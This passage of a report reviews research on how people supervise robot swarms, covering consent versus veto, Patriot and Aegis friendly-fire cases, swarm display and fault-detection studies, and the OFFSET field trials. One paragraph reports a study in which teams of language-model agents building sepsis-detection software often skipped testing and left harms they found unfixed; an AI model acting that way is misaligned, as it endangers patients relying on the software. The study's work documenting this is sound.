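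The two studies are more consistent than they seem. Acting without approval saves time, which matters a lot in a task with tight deadlines for each attack. It also lets more of the software's mistakes through, and how much harm that does depends on the kind of mistake. Lapses in awareness are especially damaging under a veto. A person who has lost track of events can still answer a request for approval, though perhaps badly, but is unlikely to interrupt an action they haven't noticed.

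Simple arithmetic helps with the choice. Suppose the operator doesn't get around to a proposed action, and a share p of such actions are bad. Under consent the action waits, which costs D if it was a good one. Under a veto it goes ahead, which costs H if it was a bad one. The veto is the better default if

pH < (1 − p)D

If the software is right 95 percent of the time, p is 0.05, and the veto is better as long as a bad action does less than 19 times as much harm as delaying a good one. Sending robots to the wrong ridge probably meets that condition, but dropping a heavy kit on an injured person or firing at the wrong vehicle does not. So one swarm can reasonably use a veto for some actions and require consent for others, as a ship does.

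Consent also has problems when plans change quickly. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart had people supervise simulated vehicles that divided tasks among themselves through a decentralized network. The software prompted the operator to consider a new plan at one of three rates. Rapid replanning raised workload and made the system perform worse. People who ignored the prompts and forced new plans at their own pace did worse than those who followed the prompts. The vehicles did better when the operator interfered less, which favors a veto, at least when the software's plans are good.

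Both experiments that compared consent with exception used at most four vehicles. With 100 robots, each announcing an action every 300 seconds, software that is right 95 percent of the time would produce one bad action a minute among 19 good ones. Results with four vehicles don't show that a person could find the bad one.

### What happened with Patriot and Aegis

Air defense crews have the longest experience with automatic weapons that a human can override. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British military inquiry found that the criteria for that class were very broad and that the jet had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably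 because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

In this case a person did approve the shot, so the crew had a chance to stop it. But they had no independent way to check the computer's answer, and their training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. It recommended more involvement by the crew.

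Ten days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew saw a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. The system was set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready, even though nobody had given an order to shoot. The crew could have stopped the launch, but they didn't know the system was about to fire.

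The Aegis system on American and Australian warships can keep a person either in the loop or on the loop. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* describes how someone sets in advance the conditions under which Aegis will recommend firing a missile or fire one by itself.

In the best-known Aegis disaster, a person made the decision to fire. On July 3, 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf while fighting small boats, killing all 290 people aboard the plane. According to the navy's investigation, the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, more than ten times the 19 seconds in the drone example. The correct altitude was available on the ship's consoles throughout, but crew members reported that the airliner was descending toward them, while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

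Requiring consent would therefore not have prevented all of these deaths. It might have saved the F/A-18 pilot, since someone would have had to give an order to fire. Someone did give that order for the Tornado and the airliner, but the crews had misidentified the aircraft. Each crew was also judging only one aircraft, while the operator of the search robots would have to assess 100 machines soon enough for an objection to matter.

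## Whether people can tell what a swarm is doing

An operator who commands the whole swarm has to know what it is doing before choosing the next order, and one with a veto has to notice when it is about to do something wrong. Both arrangements assume that a person can follow the behavior of 100 robots on a screen. If people can't, the case for supervising each robot gets stronger.

Human factors researchers call this ability situation awareness and divide it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person can be good at one level and poor at another. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to swarms. A search operator might perceive 30 dots moving east, understand that they are a flock leaving the valley, and project that they will reach the next ridge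 in two minutes.

### Recognizing a familiar pattern

*Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) found that people could, on average, still recognize a swarm behavior they had been taught when 85 percent of the robots were moving at random. In the study, 72 people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots, some moving at random and the rest gathering, flocking or dispersing. In the first video of each behavior, half of the robots moved at random. After each correct answer, the next video of that behavior had half as many robots following it. After a wrong answer, the number went back up.

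Many viewers recognized the swarm's behavior by not looking at any particular robot. One told Walker that the trick was to "unfocus my eyes and recognize the general movement pattern". Gathering was the easiest behavior to recognize. People who watched longer could recognize flocks in more noise, probably because the robots in a flock take time to start moving in the same direction.

Six of the 24 videos showed only random motion, and viewers identified these less often than any of the three behaviors. The experiment may have encouraged viewers to see patterns that weren't there, since most of the videos did contain a behavior, often hidden in a lot of noise. But a real operator who has just ordered a swarm to flock has a similar bias, because they expect to see a flock.

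The size of the swarm also matters. Fifteen percent is about 300 robots in a swarm of 2,048, but only 15 in the search swarm. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice 15 robots flocking among 85 that weren't.

### Recognizing a pattern from a few robots

An operator may not need to see the whole swarm to tell a flock from a ring. Brown and colleagues plotted the paths of sampled robots and found the pattern easy to identify from either 2 percent of the swarm over 20 time steps or 20 percent over two time steps. They also built a simple statistical classifier that used only each sampled robot's turning rate and number of neighbors. In a swarm of 100 robots, it could tell a flock from a clockwise or counterclockwise ring with high accuracy.

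Watching one robot can show an operator what the swarm is doing because every robot's motion reflects the pattern of the group. A drone flying at 5 meters per second around a ring with a radius of 50 meters turns by about 57 degrees in ten seconds, while a drone in a steady flock hardly turns. An operator watching one drone could still mistake a flock making a long turn for a ring. Watching a second drone would help, because drones in different parts of a ring face different directions.

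This result comes from the researchers' own viewing and a computer program, so it doesn't show whether operators in general can tell what a swarm is doing. The people who managed four flocks at once needed software to judge each flock's direction.

A small sample can also easily miss a fault that affects only some of the robots. If 10 of the 100 search robots have a fault, a random sample of two will miss all ten about 81 percent of the time. A sample of 20 will miss them only about 10 percent of the time, but if just one robot is faulty, it will miss that robot 80 percent of the time.

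### Seeing a summary instead of every robot

In Nunnally, Walker and colleagues' *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, 25 people guided 30 simulated robots to find six colored targets and work out which region each was in. Each person used three displays, for ten minutes each:

- With the least data, only one robot at a time could report. The screen kept the last 21 reports, so some robots might appear several times and others not at all.
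- The middle display was a summary. It showed the average position, an ellipse for the spread of the swarm, and how much the robots' headings differed. Up to four robots could also update their information every half second.
- With the most data, every robot reported its position and heading every half second.

People did poorly with the first display but well with the other two. They also gave fewer commands with the first, probably because they had to wait for enough reports to see what the swarm was doing.

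The summary included the spread of the robots' headings and updates from up to four robots, although Kolling and colleagues later described it as just the center of the swarm and the spread of its positions. The spread of headings helped people tell whether the robots had agreed on a direction. The updates allowed a group that had lost contact with the main swarm to still appear on the screen, whereas an average alone would have hidden it.

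Summaries also worked well for predicting where a swarm would go. In *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), 26 people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds and drew the area the swarm would cover at the end. The score was the area shared by the drawing and the real outline, divided by the total area covered by either. In a follow-up described by Walker, 21 people guided a flock of the same size past obstacles to a goal, pausing to mark its position and heading.

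| What people saw | Average prediction score | Time to guide the flock to the goal | Error in judging its heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot | 50.5% | No clear difference from the next two | Smallest |
| The center and two ellipses | 51.2% | No clear difference | Intermediate |
| Robots spread through the swarm | 46.9% | No clear difference | Intermediate |
| Up to eight robots at the edge | 45.5% | Longest | Largest |

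A score of 50 percent is better than it sounds, because if the two areas were equal squares, the drawing would be off by a third of the swarm's width. The type of behavior affected scores much more than the display did. Scores averaged 66 percent for a dispersing swarm, 43 percent for a gathering one and 40 percent for a flock. For flocks, predictions made in the first 15 seconds scored only 25 percent. This is a problem for the veto, since an operator has to predict a flock's path early to stop it from entering a dangerous area. Some of the gap between behaviors comes from the scoring, because a drawing error of a given size lowers the score more when the swarm covers a small area.

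Most people preferred to see every robot, even though doing so didn't improve their predictions. In the guiding task, their preferences didn't match their performance either. A designer therefore can't choose a display just by asking operators which one they like.

These results support using summaries to steer a healthy swarm. But people had to guide a group or predict its outline, and neither task involved finding a faulty robot. A display of every robot could be much better for finding faults and still perform the same as a summary in these tests.

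### Choosing the right behavior

An operator who recognizes what a swarm is doing may still not know what it will do after the next order. The people who practiced choosing between dispersing and gathering a swarm at first did only slightly better than guessing. They improved over 50 trials, but still chose the worse behavior about one time in five.

They also practiced with two behaviors in a similar task each time. The result suggests that training will help with the orders an operator uses every day, but it gives little reason to expect the same improvement with a fault that occurs once a year and looks different each time.

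### What an average hides

Suppose the search robots are spread along the valley with a standard deviation of 50 meters, and one of them drives onto a flooded road 200 meters from the center. The swarm's average position moves by 2 meters, and the standard deviation rises to about 54 meters. The operator would probably not notice either change.

If the robot is 1,000 meters away, the average moves by only 10 meters, but the standard deviation more than doubles, to 111 meters. The operator can now see that something has changed but can't tell whether one robot has wandered off or the whole swarm has spread out.

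The effect also depends on how the designer defines "center". Walker's display marked the point halfway between the outermost robots in each direction, not the robots' average position. If the other robots stretch 100 meters either side of the center, one stray robot 1,000 meters away would move that mark by 450 meters. The operator would notice at once, but might think the whole swarm had moved.

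Averages can also describe something no robot is doing. If half the swarm heads northeast and half northwest, the average heading is due north. A display of the spread would show 45 degrees, but it might show the same for a flock still settling after an order. An operator who has learned to let a flock settle would wait in both cases. If the swarm has split and the robots travel at 5 meters per second, the halves will move apart at about 7 meters per second while the operator waits.

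Some faults don't show up in the robots' movements. A search robot with mud on its camera can keep formation and drive past an injured person. Even a display of all 100 robots' positions would not reveal the problem. The operator would need a picture from that camera or a warning that the robot had detected nothing for an unusually long time.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People seem to be poor at judging how much of a swarm has stopped working properly. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment using flocking swarms in which some robots stopped agreeing with the rest. They again found that people were not competent at detecting the degradation or estimating its extent.

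This is consistent with the finding that people can recognize a flock when 85 percent of the robots are moving at random. Looking at the overall pattern helps people ignore individual robots, including those that have failed. A flock that is recognizable despite that much random movement will probably look much the same when 5 percent of its robots have failed as when 20 percent have.

People also make systematic errors about healthy groups. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that when people judged the center of a stationary group of triangles representing robots, they placed it too far in the direction the group seemed to be heading. Software can calculate the center exactly, so operators should not have to judge it by eye.

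People who know about a fault don't necessarily respond differently. In Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues' *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (2021), 23 people worked with a simulated swarm of 256 robots that searched for targets, and the participants earned ten cents for each target found. One minute into each three-minute run, between 5 and 50 percent of the robots degraded. An on-screen panel notified the participants, and each person could then change the swarm's direction once.

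The amount of degradation had no statistically significant effect on how much people trusted the swarm or how soon they stepped in. On average they acted after 33 seconds when 5 percent of the robots had degraded and after 14 seconds when half had, but individual times varied greatly. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Hamdan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who watched recordings were less willing to rely on more degraded swarms. Because the panel announced the fault, the experiment shows how people respond to a known problem, but not whether they would have noticed it themselves.

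Operators may also miss a developing fault while the swarm is still performing well. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* describes 20 trials in which novices used a swarm of robots as an automated cloakroom. The robots moved either in a grid or more freely, and performed equally well both ways. The style of motion changed how predictable the swarm seemed, but trust depended mainly on performance and reliability. If operators of search robots judge a swarm in the same way, they may keep trusting it until a fault starts to affect the search.

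In the experiment by Hunt and colleagues, the people watching for a vanishing drone knew that one would disappear every time. Real operators lack that advantage, and an operator who has watched a healthy swarm for three hours has less reason to look for a missing robot.

### Displays that draw attention to faults

Software may be able to detect some of what people miss. Capiola and colleagues also found that clustering among the robots in their simulations correlated with the swarm's reliability. A simple cluster analysis for the search robots would link any two robots less than 20 meters apart and count the separate groups. A healthy flock should form one group, so a count of three would mean that it had split. Capiola and colleagues say their own analysis needs more work before operators can use it in real time.

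Sound and touch can help too. Kolling and colleagues describe a convoy-protection experiment in which 16 people responded faster to information about a swarm's speed, strength, capability and dispersion when it came through more than one sense. An alert by sound or touch could reach an operator who is looking at another part of the map.

But each alert needs a rule for when to go off. A rule based on the number of groups would not reveal the robot with mud on its camera, and a rule based on dispersion could give false alarms whenever the operator ordered the swarm to spread out. Alerts also draw people's attention, so adding them may make an unfamiliar fault harder to find.

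Designers also need a direct test of what operators know. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people use a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target while avoiding hazards that the robots couldn't sense. The hazards appeared at random, moved or spread. The researchers occasionally paused the task to ask participants about the situation, and had them rate their own awareness after each task.

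People who answered more questions correctly tended to perform better, and their answers correlated with their own ratings. Perceiving the situation and projecting what would happen next were especially important for performance. But performance improved over several attempts while awareness stayed about the same, so people may have become better at using the controls without understanding the swarm any better. Good performance therefore doesn't prove that the operator knew what the swarm was doing.

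The main measure of performance in that study was how close the average position of the active robots was to the target. A robot that entered a hazard and shut down no longer counted toward the average. The measure works for studying how people guide the group, but an operator could score well after losing several robots, so a search team would have to count the lost robots separately.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

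No experiment described here tested whether trained operators notice unfamiliar faults that occur without warning in a swarm doing useful work. Such a test could use 100 simulated search robots and three displays: one showing every robot, one showing a summary, and one showing a summary with automatic alerts. Each operator would work for several hours with only occasional faults while handling other duties, such as checking possible survivors.

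Some faults would be familiar from training, such as a flock splitting in two. A separate team would choose the others and keep them secret from the operators and the designers of the alerts. Some faults should be visible in the summary, and others should affect only one or two robots. With one fault every half hour on average, 40 operators working four hours each would face about 320 faults, enough to compare the displays.

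The researchers would have to measure how long people took to notice a fault, because a veto is useless once the robots have driven into the river. They would also have to count false alarms. Suppose an operator judges the swarm once a minute for ten hours, and a fault is present during six of those 600 judgments. If the operator catches 90 percent of the faults and wrongly objects in 5 percent of the other judgments, there will be about five justified stops and 30 unnecessary ones. Many operators would hesitate to use the veto after that many false alarms.

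If people with the summary found unfamiliar faults as quickly and reliably as people who saw every robot, and both groups were fast enough, that would be a good reason to supervise the swarm as a whole. If only those who saw every robot succeeded, a supervisor commanding the whole swarm would still need a way to inspect individual robots. If neither group noticed the faults in time, the veto could not depend on a person spotting trouble, and the swarm would need limits set in advance, such as a boundary that no robot may cross without permission.

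## How the placements compare in tests with human operators

Most of the experiments on reading a swarm changed what people saw. Others changed how people controlled the swarm, or removed the person, and measured how well the swarm did its job. No study described here compares all four placements on one task. The tests of explicit and tacit leaders compared two ways of steering through selected robots, and the tests of consent and exception compared ways of approving actions with at most four vehicles. The closest thing to a comparison between placements comes from three laboratory studies of simulated swarms and one set of field trials.

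### Selecting robots, placing beacons or leaving the swarm alone

In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) asked 32 people, mostly students, to collect information with a simulated swarm in five-minute missions. About every four seconds, a target worth between 1 and 50 points appeared at a random place. Robots collected the points by staying near a target, which lost half a point per second when no robot was nearby. A robot's points counted only if a chain of radio links connected it to the base.

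Each person used one of two methods:

- With selection, the person drew a rectangle around some robots and gave them one of seven behaviors, such as "stop", "come" or "deploy". The order stayed with those robots wherever they went.
- With beacons, the person attached the behavior to a place on the map instead, so it applied to any robot that came near.

Both are ways of commanding groups, although a rectangle can be small enough to hold a single robot.

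Kolling and colleagues also ran the missions without an operator, using five programs. In the simplest, robots wandered at random and turned when they hit something, which is what the swarm would do if its operator gave no commands. A second program also made robots go to any target they sensed and stop there. One of the more advanced programs dispersed the robots and let a robot that found a target call its neighbors to help. The table gives the average percentage of the available information that 100 robots collected.

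| Map | People, selection | People, beacons | Random wandering | Wandering and stopping at targets | Spreading out and calling neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 49 | 38 | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| Two rooms | 38 | 33 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Scattered obstacles | 36 | 31 | 34 | 40 | 60 |
| Walls and corridors | 35 | 30 | 29 | 30 | 40 |
| Obstacles and walls, no map in advance | 37 | 34 | 35 | 33 | 61 |

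In open ground, swarms did worse with a human operator than when left alone. Random wandering spreads robots over an empty field quickly, and the operators' orders probably interfered with this.

Kolling and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to complex environments than simple programs do. People's scores fell less when obstacles appeared, but they also started lower. On the three hardest maps, people and the two simplest programs did not differ significantly. The more advanced program beat the novices on every map.

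The better programs had an advantage because they were written for this task, while the human operators had only general-purpose behaviors. To copy the second program with beacons, an operator would have needed about 225 actions in five minutes, or one every 1.3 seconds. The simulated robots also recognized every target they sensed, whereas in a real search a person often has to decide whether a blurry picture shows a survivor.

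Two experienced operators who had helped build the system also tried it. The one who used selection collected 72 percent of the information in open ground, 64 percent in the two rooms and 60 percent among the walls and corridors. The last two results are well above every program's average. Each comes from a single run by one operator, so luck may have helped, but they suggest that the novices needed more than their 25 minutes of training.

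Novices did better with selection than with beacons. A selection order changed the behavior of about 10 robots on average, and a beacon about 30. Among people who used beacons, those whose orders affected more robots tended to score lower. A misplaced beacon also keeps affecting robots until someone removes it.

The study is also one of the few to test what happens as a swarm grows. Kolling and colleagues varied the number of robots from 50 to 200 and made each robot weaker as the number rose, to keep the swarm's overall capability about the same. The programs did equally well at every size, but people did worse with larger swarms. According to the trend lines, people scored about 690 points with either method when they had 50 robots. With 200 robots, they scored about 570 with selection and 470 with beacons. They gave no more orders to a large swarm than to a small one, so each order covered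 more robots and suited them less well.

The study compared people who gave orders with programs that ran alone. Nobody in it acted as a supervisor, so it can't show how well the same people would have done with a veto. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) nevertheless cites it as evidence that people do better as supervisors than as operators.

### How much influence an operator should have

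A designer can also let the operator command the whole swarm but limit how strongly the robots respond. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) considers this for a swarm modeled on honeybees looking for a nest. Robots leave a central hub, search for sites and return to advertise what they find, advertising better sites for longer. Other robots then go to look. Once enough have gathered at one site, the whole swarm moves there.

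In simulations without an operator, most of the 100 robots settled on the best site in eight of ten environments. In the other two, about 70 percent chose a worse site closer to the hub, and fewer than 9 percent chose the best one. Traps caught up to 40 percent of the robots.

An operator who knew about the traps or the distant site could help, but Crandall and colleagues argue that the more influence the operator has, the less the swarm can tolerate faults, including the operator's own mistakes. In their example, an operator learns that the hub will soon be in danger and places a beacon to draw the search elsewhere. If the beacon pulls too strongly, the robots settle on a poor site right next to it, and if it pulls too weakly, they may choose an excellent site that is still in the danger area. Crandall and colleagues propose beacons that expire and that robots sometimes ignore. They did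 not test this on people, and the trade-off between influence and fault tolerance was still a hypothesis.

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) reports a test in which 36 people used beacons to guide a swarm of 100 simulated robots. Each person guided the swarm in three environments, for up to 16 minutes each. The beacons lasted about seven seconds. One group could have eight beacons active at once, and a second group could have only one. A third group had one beacon and a software limiter, which let between one and five robots leave toward the beacon and held back any others until those had returned.

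Each operator also worked once with an accurate map, once with a map that left out the best site, and once with a map that had wrong site qualities. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 69% |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 61% |
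| One beacon with limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 50% |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site 34 percent of the time, so operators helped at every level of influence. The overall differences between the three levels were not statistically significant, but the effect of influence depended on the map.

Operators with eight beacons did best with bad maps and worst with accurate ones, although strong influence might be expected to do the most harm when the operator has bad information. With bad maps, they used the extra beacons to explore and to check what the map showed. In four of the 12 runs with eight beacons and an accurate map, the swarm never reached a decision. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators could prevent agreement by placing beacons too persistently.

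The simulated operators that Ashcraft and colleagues tried beforehand had behaved quite differently from the human ones. One kept sending robots to whichever site its map rated highest. With eight beacons and a bad map, it did not get the best site in any of 60 runs. The limiter raised this operator's overall success rate from 33 to 52 percent, but came last with real people. Any result that rests on a simulated operator should therefore be treated with caution, including the estimate that about 40 stakeholders can turn a flock into a ring.

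Strong influence can still be dangerous when mistakes destroy robots. In a separate simulation, traps that the operator did not know about surrounded the best site. The swarm lost at least 80 percent of its robots with a stronger type of beacon and at most 21 percent with a weaker one. An operator can correct a bad map by exploring only if enough robots survive.

### People and collectives choosing targets together

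In Ashcraft and colleagues' study, people spent much of their time trying to get the swarm to reach a decision. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) gave operators more direct ways to affect a decision. Each of 28 people supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones at once. Each group, or collective, had to find the best target within its range and move there. A decision was hard if the best target was farther away than poorer ones, because drones found nearby targets sooner and could check them more often.

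The screen showed each collective as a single symbol, with no individual drones. An operator could make three requests:

- "Investigate" made ten uncommitted drones favor a target.
- "Abandon" made drones drop their support for a target, and the collective ignored it from then on.
- "Decide" committed two drones to a target that at least 30 percent of the collective already favored, and those two quickly won over the rest.

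"Abandon" works much like a veto, and the other two requests are group commands.

Cody and colleagues tested a fast decision rule that favored nearby targets and a slower one that corrected for distance. In a third condition, the collectives had no decision rule, so the operator had to make every choice.

| Who decides | Correct, all decisions | Correct, hard decisions | Minutes per decision | Requests per minute for each decision |
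|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast rule alone | 52% | 7% | 2.5 | none |
| Slow rule alone | 75% | 64% | 4.8 | none |
| Fast rule and operator | 79% | 56% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Slow rule and operator | 88% | 81% | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| Operator alone | 93% | 88% | 5.3 | 1.33 |

Operators made both rules more accurate and the slow rule faster. People who made every choice themselves were not significantly more accurate than people who worked with the slow rule, although they took more than a minute longer per decision and made twice as many requests.

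How well a veto works also depends on the swarm's decision rule. Over 12 decisions, operators used "abandon" against targets that already had at least 10 percent support an average of 4.8 times with the fast rule and 2.2 times with the slow one. Even with these interventions, only 56 percent of the hard decisions were right under the fast rule. An operator can correct some of the fast rule's mistakes, but improving the rule helped more.

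However, people reported less mental demand and less time pressure when they made every choice themselves than when they shared the decisions. With either rule, a collective might commit before the operator had acted, so the operator had to hurry. This complicates the argument that a veto takes the least effort, because waiting for a swarm to make a mistake can be tiring even when the operator does little. But people always did the condition without a rule last, after two rounds of practice, which may explain some of their accuracy and the low demand they reported.

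The task also made the operators' choice easier. Once drones had assessed a target, the screen showed its quality as a shade of green, so operators could see which target was best. An operator choosing between two ravines for the search robots would have to judge from worse evidence.

### One commander in the field

The main evidence from real vehicles comes from OFFSET, a DARPA program that tested swarms in mock towns. At its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders, who usually took turns in shifts of 1 to 3.5 hours. Their swarm included up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, along with simulated vehicles that appeared on the same map. The vehicles searched for tags that stood for civilians, enemy fighters, bombs and intelligence, and then had to find and secure an important target.

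The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and could not see the vehicles directly. The commander gave orders called "tactics", such as watching a building from outside, exploring its interior or surrounding it. The commander could assign a tactic to named vehicles or to a labeled group, or let a central program called the dispatcher pick suitable vehicles nearby. Much of the work followed plans prepared before the mission. On one day, a plan with eight tactics sent out dozens of vehicles at the start. Adams compared the commander to a football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it, according to Oregon State University.

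The commanders usually directed groups, but they turned to individual vehicles when something went wrong. If a vehicle stayed blocked for a long time, the commander could nudge it, stop it or call it back. In one three-minute period, a commander sent out ground robots in tactics that mostly used one to four robots each. Naming the vehicles gave the commander the most control, but it took longer and often raised the workload.

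Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and classified 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3 percent) as overload. The busiest shift was a demonstration for visitors, when the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes of that shift, 16 percent of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 percent afterwards. Commanders usually waited for blocked vehicles to get moving on their own, but this time the commander intervened early. Waiting can evidently save the operator work, apart from any benefit to the swarm.

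The 3 percent figure is rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues filled in the visual part of the workload with an average from a model of a different task. This gap matters because one of the commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload. The noise meter also failed much of the time.

Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. It is fair to conclude that either of them can supervise 100 robots alone, but a soldier after a short course might do much worse. Other people also changed batteries, watched for safety problems and walked through the launch area to revive drones put out of action during the exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work into five roles. Its commander set the objectives and revised the plan but did not command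 the swarm directly.

The dispatcher is the most important detail for deciding where a supervisor should attach. The vehicles planned their own routes, but this central program passed on the commander's orders and often chose which vehicles would carry them out. The trials therefore show that one trained person can command more than 100 vehicles through a central computer, but they are much weaker evidence about a decentralized swarm.

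### A result from teams of software agents

When several people or machines share a job, someone still has to check the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a system very different from a swarm, teams of language-model agents that work through messages and shared files. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to identify hospital patients with sepsis, which had to balance missed cases against the cost of treatment. With three of the five models tested, the share of cases the teams' software caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower than with software built by a single agent. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix the harm they found. Having them review each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the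 software, helped with most models, and adding a written safety document made the improvement more reliable. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and no people took part. The result doesn't carry over to the swarm itself, because a search robot that only follows its neighbors has no comparable sense of whose job something is. But it gives a human team running a swarm some reason to make one person responsible for checking the whole search.

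### What the tests share and what they leave out

In the laboratory studies, people helped most when the swarm had a weakness they could see and correct. For example, the fast decision rule favored nearby targets, and operators could see a better one farther away. In the foraging task on open ground, the robots were already doing well and the novices could do little to help. An operator with 100 search robots should probably leave them alone while they cover an open field and pay more attention when they are about to choose the nearest ravine.

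These studies aren't enough to rank the four placements. None of them included steering through leaders, although all included group commands. Only the target study included the veto, as one of three requests, and the commanders in the field turned to individual vehicles mainly as exceptions. The scores also can't be compared across studies, because one measures how often the best site was chosen (69 percent) and another measures how much of the information was collected (49 percent).

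The participants were a poor sample of future operators because nearly all were either novices with minutes of training or people who had helped build the system. The large gap between those groups in the foraging study suggests that a few weeks of training could change the results, perhaps including which method works best. The laboratory studies also measured average success, but a real search could do well on average and still leave one person behind.

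In a direct comparison, trained operators would use all four placements with the same swarm. Four placements can be ordered 24 ways, so 24 or 48 operators could use each order equally often, which would keep practice from favoring whichever placement came last. The robots' decision rules would have to stay the same throughout, because in the target study, changing only the rule raised accuracy on hard decisions from 56 to 81 percent for the same people using the same controls.

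## What survives jamming, failed robots and captured robots

Scharre argues that a swarm with no central controller "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto", although an enemy could hijack some of its robots. This argument is about how the robots coordinate with one another. Connecting a supervisor adds a link that an enemy could jam or take over, and that faults could spread through.

### When 20 of the 100 robots lose contact

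Suppose 20 of the 100 search robots go behind a ridge that blocks all radio contact with the operator and the other 80. The 20 can still communicate among themselves. The effect depends on how the operator supervises the swarm:

| Placement | What the operator loses | What the 20 robots do |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot | Their reports, and any chance to help them | Work well for up to 300 seconds, then worse |
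| Selected leaders | Any leaders among the 20 | Follow one another, and any leader among them |
| The whole group | The ability to change their behavior | Carry on with the last order they received |
| Veto | Notice of their plans, and the power to stop them | Go ahead, unless their permission expires |

If the ridge cuts off 20 robots at random, the chance of losing at least one of five leaders is about 68 percent, but the chance of losing all five is only about 1 in 4,900. Losing all five is much more likely if the leaders travel together at the front.

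Under group command, the next order may cause more trouble than the lost link, because only part of the swarm receives it. If the operator calls the swarm back, 80 robots return while 20 keep searching. If the operator instead changes the spacing between robots, the two parts of the swarm will follow different spacing rules when they meet again.

Scharre also points out that robots that coordinate by watching one another, as flocking animals do, are immune to direct jamming of their communications. But the operator's orders still travel by radio, so a jammed flock can keep flying with nobody able to correct it. Jamming disrupts steering through leaders the least, because only the leaders need a working receiver and the others can watch them move.

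In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, Zhu and colleagues permanently disabled up to two-thirds of the robots in a swarm that organizes itself into a tree. In other tests, they temporarily cut off communication or vision across the whole system. In every trial with permanent losses among real robots, the remaining robots reorganized and got back into position with little error. The tests measured whether the robots held their formation, but not whether a robot that took over at the top of the tree had the operator's last order.

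### Why a partly failed robot can do more harm than a dead one

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) analyzes a swarm that stays together by radio. Each robot regularly broadcasts its identity and those of its neighbors. When a robot loses contact with a neighbor, it checks how many of its other neighbors are still in contact with the lost neighbor, and turns around if there are too few. Robots that can see a target beacon turn around whenever they lose contact with a neighbor. The difference in motion between these robots and the rest moves the whole swarm toward the beacon.

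A robot that loses all power drops out of this network, and the others drive around it. A robot that loses only its motors keeps broadcasting, so its neighbors still treat it as a member and try to stay near it. A few such robots can slow the swarm or stop it from reaching the beacon. A robot whose radio fails wanders off, which does the swarm little harm but leaves a loose robot in the area.

Winfield and Nembrini considered how six kinds of fault would affect five swarm behaviors. Of the 30 combinations, they judged 15 to have no effect on the swarm, nine to have a minor effect and six to be serious. All six serious combinations involved a robot that stayed in place while its radio worked. These judgments came from reasoning, not measurement, and concern faults in a small share of the robots.

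They also tried a formula for the chance that a swarm of N robots works:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail while its radio works, and p₆ is the probability that it fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots. By this formula, a swarm of three works 99.6 percent of the time and a swarm of 100 about 90 percent, because each additional robot could become an anchor.

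The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that a single anchor stops the swarm. Winfield (2008) describes a trial in which two of ten robots lost their motors within seconds of the start. The two held the swarm back for a while, but the other eight eventually overcame the drag. Still, in *On fault tolerance and scalability of swarm robotic systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield reject the common assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default.

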